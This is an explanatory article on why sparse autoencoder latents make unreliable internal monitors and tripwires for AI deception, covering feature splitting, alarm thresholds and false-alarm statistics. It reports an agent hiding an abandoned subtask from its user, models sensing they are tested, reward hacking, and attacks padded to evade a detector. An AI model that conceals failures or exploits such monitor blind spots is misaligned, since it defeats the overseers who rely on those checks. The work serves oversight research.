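# Feature splitting, absorption and overlap as limits on monitoring AI models through their internal features

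## Sparse autoencoders and internal monitors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a long list of units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of the units respond to something a person can recognise, such as watermelons, words that begin with L, or harmful requests. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

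Researchers hope to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for monitoring. If an SAE unit were active whenever a model was deceiving someone, a developer could watch that unit and step in. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues warned in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that the units may be "inherently unreliable classifiers", which matters most to people who want to track behaviour such as deception. A concept can be spread over several units (feature splitting). A general unit can fail to activate on cases that a more specific unit covers (feature absorption). Units for related concepts can also overlap, so that one activates on the other's cases. These problems arise from how a language model stores information and from what SAE training rewards.

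### Activations, features and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nobody can identify a concept from the raw numbers, but a list of *n* numbers also defines an arrow that points in a particular direction in *n*-dimensional space.

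Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the hypothesis on which most of this work rests: models represent features, meaning concepts such as "royalty" or "female", as directions in activation space. If feature *i* has the direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum

$$x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

The classic example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a single word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The computation from text to features can be arbitrarily complicated, since only the last step, from features to activation, is linear.

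Features whose directions are at right angles do not interfere with one another, but a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* such directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, a state called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at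 full strength also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of that angle, on each of its two neighbours. This false reading, called interference, does little harm as long as features are rare, because neighbours seldom appear together.

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more features than the pentagon suggests. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model with a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold a vast number of features with only slight interference. This doesn't show that real models do so, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy models.

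Superposition would explain why a model's own neurons so often seem to respond to several unrelated things, and it is the usual reason for training an SAE. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disagrees. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are legible without an SAE. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The count rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, so there would be many neurons to read even if each one were clear. The more telling result for monitoring so far comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), in which selected neurons generally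 detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of *n* numbers and turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of *m* numbers, most of them zero, from which it then rebuilds the original. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give the general form, which with a ReLU reads:

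$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. Each of the *m* units, or latents, has its own row of weights in $W_{\text{enc}}$. The encoder multiplies the activation by that row, adds a constant and applies the ReLU, which makes each latent's value zero or positive. A latent fires when its value is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent that fires adds its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, to the output, scaled by the latent's value. The latents and their directions form the dictionary, and *m* is the width.

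A sparse autoencoder learns separate weights for when a latent fires (its encoder row) and for the direction it contributes (its decoder column). Training can therefore produce a latent with a sensible direction but an odd rule for when to fire.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss as small as possible. In the basic version it is

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

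The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the strengths of all the latents, and λ sets how much each unit of strength adds to the loss. The two terms conflict, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that making an SAE sparser at a fixed width usually makes its reconstructions worse. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on a token. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the open model Qwen3-1.7B, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. At 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80, about one latent in 800 fires on a given token.

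The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, which affects alarms that rely on them. Suppose one latent, with activation *f* and a decoder direction of length one, has to reproduce a feature of strength *a*. The loss is then $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The activation is therefore always lower than the feature's strength, and when *a* is below λ/2 the loss is smallest at zero, so the latent doesn't activate on the weakest instances.

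Newer designs separate which latents fire from how strongly they fire. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced, give each latent its own learned threshold. They set activations below the threshold to zero, leave those above it unchanged, and penalise the number of active latents instead of their strength.

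None of these losses includes a term for whether a latent means anything. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE that fires one latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no interesting structure. Real SAEs also lose information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A monitor that reads only the latents has no access to the lost information.

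### Latents, features and labels

Many papers use "feature" for both a concept in the model and a unit of the SAE, which hides the problem that the two may not match, and a monitor has to deal with that problem. Here, a feature is a concept that the model represents in its activations, whether or not any tool has found it, and a latent is one unit of an SAE. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make the same distinction in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, where they describe SAE units as learned approximations of a model, unlike neurons, which are part of it.

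No one has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's latents against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this as the reason the field judges SAEs by indirect measures. Chanin tested some of those measures on artificial activations mixed from 16,384 known directions, where one can count how many directions an SAE recovers. Human concepts also need not match single features. For example, a model might represent "is the letter L" as "is a capital L or is a lowercase l".

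After training, latents have only numbers. To name one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common. Chanin and colleagues did this with two latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Latent 7112 fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Latent 7657 fired on tokens such as "LC" and "LIFT", so it looked like the uppercase counterpart.

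Because there are thousands of latents to label, a language model usually reads the passages that activate each latent most strongly and writes a short description. A second language model then uses the description, without seeing the latent's activations, to predict which new passages will activate the latent. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

Labels can still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "fires on *stop*" scored highly because it covered every case where the unit fired, and the scoring put little weight on the many other uses of "stop" where it didn't. This matters little to someone browsing a dictionary, but an alarm for the word "stop" built on that label would miss most uses of the word.

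Even a carefully written label doesn't show how many instances of a concept a latent misses. The label is based on the latent's top passages, which show how often the concept is present when the latent fires. A monitor depends on how often the latent fires when the concept is present, and that can't be estimated from passages chosen because the latent fired. For example, if a latent fires on 40 of 100 harmful requests and on nothing else, all its examples will be harmful requests and the label "harmful requests" will look accurate, but the monitor will miss the other 60. Tian and colleagues also use harmful requests as their example, and note that a latent's activating examples can't show whether it fires on all of them.

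### Probes and ablation

To find the missing cases, a researcher needs another way to detect the concept. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from examples that people have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers. Training finds one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for one class and low for the other. The weights form a direction that can be compared with a latent's decoder direction. An SAE finds its directions without labels, whereas a probe looks for only one concept and is limited by the quality of its labelled examples.

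A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only *k* latents of an SAE. To choose them, Chanin and colleagues trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty and kept the *k* with the largest weights. They then trained an ordinary probe on those alone. If the probe does well with *k* = 1, a single latent carries most of the concept, but if it needs more, the concept is spread across several. In a later audit, Chanin tested k-sparse probes on a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 113 classification datasets and got an accuracy of 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five.

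A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Ablation tests whether the model uses it by setting a latent to zero while the model is running and measuring how the output changes. In the experiments of Chanin and colleagues, Gemma had to name the first letter of a word. They took the model's score for the correct letter, subtracted the average score for the 25 wrong ones, and recorded how much this difference changed when they zeroed a latent. They also added back the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that the SAE's errors would not affect the result. A large drop means that the model was relying on the information the latent carried. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because other latents may carry the same information or the latent may already have been at zero.

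### Monitors and tripwires

A monitor is a system meant to detect concerning behaviour in an AI model as it runs and trigger automated safeguards or human review (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026). It can check the model's actions and written output, including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It can also check the model's activations.

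Written reasoning is easier to understand than internal features, but it may be getting less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Silent reasoning gives a reader of the transcript less evidence, though it is not misbehaviour in itself. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from working mainly on a complete account of how models compute towards nearer-term safety work, including monitoring for misalignment that models do not verbalise.

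There is already some evidence that models represent things internally that they don't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's shorter account, *natural language autoencoders*, reports that the descriptions suggested awareness of a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems used to test models, compared with under 1% in real conversations. The training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods.

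Monitors of this kind do not have to use sparse autoencoders. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on its task).

A tripwire is a monitor that triggers a response, such as halting the model or calling in a human reviewer, when an internal signal passes a threshold. With an SAE, an operator chooses a latent *i* and a threshold τ, and the tripwire triggers whenever $f_i(\mathbf{x}) > \tau$ on any token. Its recall is the share of true cases it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set it off. Lowering τ increases recall but usually causes more false alarms. A linear probe gives a graded score on every token, so an operator can keep lowering the threshold until the probe catches every case. With a latent, the operator can lower the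 threshold only to zero. If the latent is exactly zero on a deceptive answer, as it is on nearly all harmless text, no choice of τ can distinguish the two.

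## Specifying what a tripwire must catch

Before anyone can judge whether a latent works as an alarm, its operator has to choose the event to catch, whether to decide on each token, reply or session, where to set the threshold, how many false alarms to accept, and what to do when the alarm goes off. These choices should come before the search for latents, since someone who already knows which latents fire can define the event, such as deception, to suit them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Xueping Gao, 2026) puts these choices, with several others, into a contract that the tester fixes in advance. Most of the evidence so far comes from probes and other classifiers, but the same alarm calculations apply to latents.

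### The event

The word "deception" is too broad to serve as a target. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrow it to knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false. Their definition does not require intent, and it excludes statements that are true but misleading. They accept three kinds of evidence of what a model believes: a clear fact earlier in the conversation, a different answer once they remove the pressure to lie, or training that instilled the belief.

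*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what an agent tells its user with the record of what it did, and counts concealment and evasive wording as deception, as well as false claims. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the playlist additions the user had asked for, gave up on the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions. The paper treats this kind of omission as deception, but a tripwire for knowing falsehoods might not fire on it even when working correctly. Failures that the agent reports honestly don't count as deception, so a latent that fires on failure in general would raise false alarms.

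The event also needs a defined starting point. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a hidden side task and had a judge model mark the first step that pursued it. That step and all later ones count as positives, and earlier steps count as negatives, even though the agent had the secret instruction from the start. If a probe detects the instruction before the agent acts on it, the detection therefore counts as a false alarm.

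### The unit of decision

A latent has a value on every token, and sometimes the token is the right unit to monitor. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) uses SAE latents to label the topic of each token, because a response can change topic halfway through. However, a reviewer usually has to handle a whole reply or session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a safe sequence as one false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold.

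This makes long sequences expensive. If a harmless session offers *n* chances of a false alarm, each independent and with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Gao calculates that a session with ten independent chances for a false alarm, each with a 5% probability, has a 40% chance of at least one. If the false alarms always occur together, the session's rate stays at 5%, so the actual rate depends on how much they cluster.

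The average latent in the 65,000-latent SAE described earlier fires on about one token in 800. If its firings were independent, it would fire at least once in 71% of 1,000-token replies. Real firings cluster, which lowers that figure, but a tripwire that triggers on any value above zero is still a poor choice for long text. If false alarms are to occur in only 0.1% of these replies, the tripwire can trigger falsely on only about one token in a million, again assuming independence.

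Published detection and false positive rates can use different units. Zhang and colleagues report a probe that catches 57% of runs containing a false claim, with a false positive rate of 2% per turn. Over 16 turns, the average length in their benchmark, that rate could mean false alarms on as many as 28% of honest runs if the turns were independent.

How a monitor combines its token scores matters just as much. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. A third, which used the highest average from any ten-token window, missed 3%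 of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

### False alarms and the response to them

Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and ten of them are bad. A tripwire has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1% per session. Each day it catches eight bad sessions and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 8 in 1,008, or 0.8%. In general, if a fraction π of sessions is bad,

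$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false positive rate}}$$

The false positive rate would have to fall to about eight in a million for half the alarms to be true at the same recall.

This problem is hard to see in ordinary test sets because they contain so many bad cases. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors, which reads an agent's tool calls, caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. On a test set that was half attacks, its precision would be about 80%. At an attack rate of 2% it is 7.6%, and at 0.1% it is 0.4%.

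A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the tester uses. The same detector flagged 12% of plainly benign sessions and 39% of harmless sessions built to resemble attacks. A tripwire for deception would need to be tested on similarly hard cases, such as fiction about liars or honest discussion of fraud.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response to an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues list halting the model, calling in a human and passing the case to a stronger checker among the possible responses. A false alarm that halts the model interrupts an innocent user, whereas a second check mostly costs money. For a customer-service system, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) puts the cost of an error that reaches a customer at $50 and the cost of reviewing a correct draft at $0.42. At those prices, and if review always stops the error, checking alarms is worth the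 money when at least one in about 120 is true. The illustrative tripwire falls just short, with one true alarm in 126, though missing a case of serious deception could cost far more than $50.

Developers often put a lightweight monitor in front of a more accurate one. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first classifier in a system at Anthropic passed about 10% of traffic to the second. That rate would be far too high for a single-stage alarm that refused every flagged request. A later version, with a linear probe as its first stage, had a final flag rate of only 0.05% of production traffic. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues at Google weighted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but weighted false alarms on harmless security questions less heavily than missed attacks.

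### Why accuracy and AUROC mislead

A monitor that never raises an alarm would be right on 99.999% of the sessions in the example. The tripwire catches eight of the ten bad sessions but is right on only 99.9% of all sessions, so it scores lower on accuracy than a monitor that catches nothing.

The usual alternative is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't change with the share of bad cases, but it averages recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 0.1% count for only a thousandth of the average. A monitor could catch nothing at those rates and still score 0.999.

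Real monitors show a milder form of this. The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect false claims has an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall drops from 57% to 19% when the permitted false positive rate per turn is lowered from 2% to 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with language models that read an agent's actions. The AUROCs were similar, but on one agent their best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a strong text monitor at a 1% false positive rate. Because they set the thresholds on the test data, the recall figures for all the monitors are somewhat optimistic.

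Gao set thresholds on data separate from the test data, as an operator would have to. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Another monitor, which predicted whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in its tool results, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases. It also raised no false alarms, so its threshold was above every score in the test. AUROC does not measure whether a threshold carries over to new cases, because it is calculated without one.

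Training for AUROC can be the wrong aim. When Gao trained a monitor to do well only at false positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. The method isn't reliable, since a similar attempt at 5% lowered recall. The 10% result still means that anyone choosing between latents should compare their recall at the same low false positive rate, as Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) do for harm monitors. The rate must be the same because any monitor catches more by flagging more.

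### Setting the threshold

An operator sets the threshold by running the monitor on harmless sessions and seeing how high the scores go. The smaller the permitted rate, the more sessions this takes. To be 95% sure that the false positive rate is at most α, Gao requires at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. The reasoning is that if the true rate were above α, a run of *m* cases without a false alarm would be unlikely. For a 5% rate the minimum is 59 cases, and for 0.1% it is 2,995. With the bare minimum, the threshold has to sit at the highest harmless score, which may be too high to catch much. A hundred tokens from one conversation do not count as a hundred cases, since they are not independent.

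The guarantee holds only while live traffic resembles the sessions used for calibration. In Gao's tests with planted instructions, thresholds meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 19% to 20% on new tasks.

Bad sessions are harder to find than harmless ones. If one session in 100,000 is bad, a test of 10,000 ordinary sessions has about a 90% chance of containing no bad ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour too rare to appear in development can become prominent at the scale of deployment. Testers therefore have to stage or collect bad cases, and a small collection gives only a rough estimate of recall. Catching eight out of ten, for example, is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

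Scarce examples are less of an obstacle to training a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on one to ten positive examples. For their best probes, using 1,750 negative examples instead of a balanced set raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by an average of 9 percentage points, though measuring this gain still required a full, balanced test set.

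### The cost of watching several latents

If a concept is spread over several latents, sounding the alarm when any of them fires can catch more cases, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose the concept in the example needs 20 latents, each with independent false alarms on 0.1% of sessions. The chance that at least one fires on a harmless session is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%, which means roughly 19,800 false alarms a day. Even if the group caught all ten bad sessions, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be true. Bringing the group's false alarm rate back to 0.1% would require a rate of about 0.005% for each latent, and the higher thresholds would miss some of the cases that the extra latents were meant to catch.

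Zhang and colleagues' three deception probes caught fewer bad runs together than one of them caught alone. At a false positive rate of 2% per turn, the probe for false claims caught 21 of 37 bad runs. An alarm triggered by any of the three probes (for false claims, concealment and evasion) caught 14 of 39. The broader target added only two bad runs, so it can't explain why the combined alarm caught seven fewer. That was probably because the combined alarm needed stricter thresholds to stay within 2%.

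If the latents fire independently, the group's false positive rate is close to the highest it could be. If all 20 fired on the same harmless sessions, the group's rate would be only 0.1%, so the operator needs to measure the group's rate as well as each latent's. Whether broader monitoring is worthwhile also depends on how common the bad cases are. In the customer-service example, *From Correlation to Cause* found that using an SAE monitor alone was cheapest when 2% of drafts contained errors, but adding a second monitor and acting on either alarm was cheapest when 20% did.

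### Random and systematic misses

Low recall on single steps matters less if the monitor has several chances to catch a bad episode. For example, if a deceptive episode has five steps and the monitor catches each independently with probability 0.6, it misses all five with probability $0.4^5$, about 1%, so it catches about 99% of episodes.

Now suppose that the monitor catches every step of most episodes but misses every step of one kind, which makes up 40% of the total. Its recall on single steps is still 60%, but its recall on episodes is also 60%, however many steps it watches. Watching more steps only adds chances for false alarms. A test on isolated steps cannot distinguish this monitor from the first one, so testers need to score whole episodes and break the results down by kind of episode.

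Adding a second monitor helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examined two automated triage agents that were each wrong about 19% of the time. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%, about 3.5 times as many.

Someone who knows where a monitor fails can cause systematic misses on purpose. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text carrying each attack, the recall of the detector described above fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the padded attacks still worked on the agent. Feature absorption can cause systematic misses without an attacker, by consistently stopping a general latent from activating on a particular kind of case.

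## Feature splitting and how to collect all the latents of a concept

An alarm that reads only one latent will miss any kind of case that a different latent covers. This often happens because of feature splitting, in which one general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several specific latents in a wider one. An alarm can avoid this by reading all the specific latents together, but it is hard to know when the set is complete, because wider SAEs keep producing finer latents and still have none for some concepts.

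### Splitting in wider and wider dictionaries

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer language model and looked for latents that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent SAE had one such latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. The 4,096-latent SAE had three, and the 16,384-latent SAE had many more.

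Of the three latents at the middle width, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes readable text. Together the three appeared to cover everything the original latent had covered, but any one alone looked like a base64 detector that skipped some strings for no clear reason. An operator who sorts test cases into the obvious kinds could easily miss a division like that between readable and unreadable contents.

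Bricken and colleagues' narrowest SAE had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and their wider ones had separate latents for "the" in text on machine learning, abstract algebra and the theory of gravitation. But they found that latents could also merge from one width to the next. An operator therefore can't just replace a general latent with the latents it split into, since some of those may also fire on cases that a different latent used to cover.

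They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that narrower dictionaries return a less specific version of that set. If so, widening the dictionary would eventually stop yielding new features, and a narrow dictionary would be a usable summary in the meantime.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran the next, much larger test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model of that year. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had concepts that were missing from the smallest. Both had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents of the smallest.

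Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs among 34 million latents, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked. For each concept, they ran a short prompt through the model, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had a model write descriptions of them, and asked a person whether any description picked out the concept. A borough whose latent ranked below fifth would count as missing, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

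Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of a concept having its own latent passed 50% when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents (those that still fired). The largest SAE had only about 12 million live latents, because 65% of its latents were dead. It had eight times as many latents as the middle SAE but only about four times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need around a billion live latents to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

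That estimate is discouraging for anyone who wants to catch rare behaviour. Lying is a common subject in text, but an AI agent hiding a failed task from its user may be very rare in the SAE's training data. The information can survive without a dedicated latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for New York State would together identify New York City. A monitor could catch the concept by reading such a combination, but nobody would find the combination by searching the labels for "New York City".

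Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents by starting each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their SAE for GPT-4 were dead, so it had more live latents than Anthropic's SAE with 34 million. In their tests on smaller SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, those with more latents generally scored better on every measure of quality, including how well the best single latent predicted the label in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks.

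That last result is weaker for a tripwire than it sounds, because the test read each latent's value before the TopK step zeroed the smaller ones. A latent could score well in the test but stay at zero on many true cases in normal use. Gao and colleagues also warn that overly broad labels, like the one for "stop" described earlier, become a more severe problem as latents get more specific. Splitting therefore makes it harder to collect a concept's latents by reading their descriptions.

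### Counting the latents of one concept

Chanin and colleagues look for splits with the k-sparse probes described earlier. Their measure of success is F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The researchers train a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They calculate each probe's F1 score on words held back from training. F1 reaches 1 only if the probe catches every case and raises no false alarms. Whenever adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count a split.

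The lowercase and uppercase latents for the letter L described earlier, 7112 and 7657, both belong to an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Moving from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. For the letter N, no additional latent made a noticeable difference. The threshold of 0.03 is a judgement based on curves of F1 against the number of latents, and Chanin and colleagues report that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 separates the two patterns well.

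This test examines a single dictionary, so it doesn't show that a narrower SAE would have had one latent for the whole letter. Gemma may represent the two cases separately and have no general feature for L. Either way, an alarm for words that begin with L has to read both latents. Chanin and colleagues regard a split like this one as fairly harmless because both halves are easy to identify.

Across the SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents that Google DeepMind published for Gemma 2 2B, the average number of splits per letter rose as L0 fell, meaning as the SAEs became sparser. An operator who picks a very sparse SAE because its latents look clean will therefore probably need more latents for each concept.

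The threshold works for counting clear splits, but it is too coarse to show when a monitor's set of latents is complete. Suppose the latents chosen so far raise no false alarms and catch 95% of cases. Their F1 is 0.974, so a latent that caught all the remaining cases would add only 0.026 and wouldn't count as a split. The threshold can miss a larger gap if it is spread over many latents. If one latent catches 80% of cases and ten others each catch a different 2%, again without false alarms, none of the ten raises F1 by more than about 0.012. An operator who relied on the threshold would find no split and miss a fifth of the cases.

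F1 also depends on how common true cases are in the test set, so when building a monitor it is safer to add latents until recall at a fixed false positive rate stops rising.

### Separating new information from finer detail

When a wider SAE has latents that a narrower one lacks, they may be finer versions of the narrower SAE's latents or they may carry something new. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SAE stitching to distinguish the two. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can move a latent from one SAE to another and see whether the reconstruction gets better or worse.

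Adding the new latent lowers the error if it carries information the narrow SAE could not represent. If the narrow SAE already represented that information, the stitched SAE includes it twice. For example, if the narrow SAE correctly reconstructs a feature at strength 1, a duplicate latent brings the total to 2 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1.

Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use a shortcut based on decoder directions. They take the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A latent *i* from the wide SAE, with direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, counts as novel if even its closest match among the narrow SAE's directions $\mathbf{d}'_j$ falls below a threshold θ:

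$$\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) < \theta$$

Otherwise it counts as a reconstruction latent. They chose the threshold θ by adding latents one at a time and measuring the change in error. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, latents below 0.7 tended to lower the error and those above it tended to raise it. For two of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries the threshold was 0.4, so the value doesn't carry over between models.

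The stitching itself then has two stages:

1. Add the novel latents to the narrow SAE one by one. The error falls, and L0 rises because there are more latents to fire.
2. Link every reconstruction latent to all the narrow latents whose directions are similar enough, and swap each linked group as a whole, taking out the old latents and putting in the new. L0 generally falls, because the wide SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents.

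After both stages, the narrow SAE has become the wide one. When Leask and colleagues went from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 1,536, they found that 657 of the wider SAE's latents (43%) were novel. Adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%, about half the total difference between the two SAEs. One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the narrow SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the narrow SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the wider SAE's rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

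Novel latents show that the narrower dictionary was incomplete. If a concept appears only among them, an operator can't fully repair the alarm by combining latents from the narrow SAE, because those latents miss part of the information. However, the 43% figure is weak evidence about large dictionaries, because the narrower SAE had only as many latents as GPT-2 Small has dimensions and was bound to leave a lot out.

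### Latents that break down into parts

Some of the reconstruction latents were similar to several narrow latents at once, which is the merging that Bricken and colleagues had noticed. Leask and colleagues explain it with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second arrangement even though the extra latents add no information.

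An alarm for "blue" could read one latent in the smaller dictionary, but in the larger one it would need the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, none of which would be labeled just "blue".

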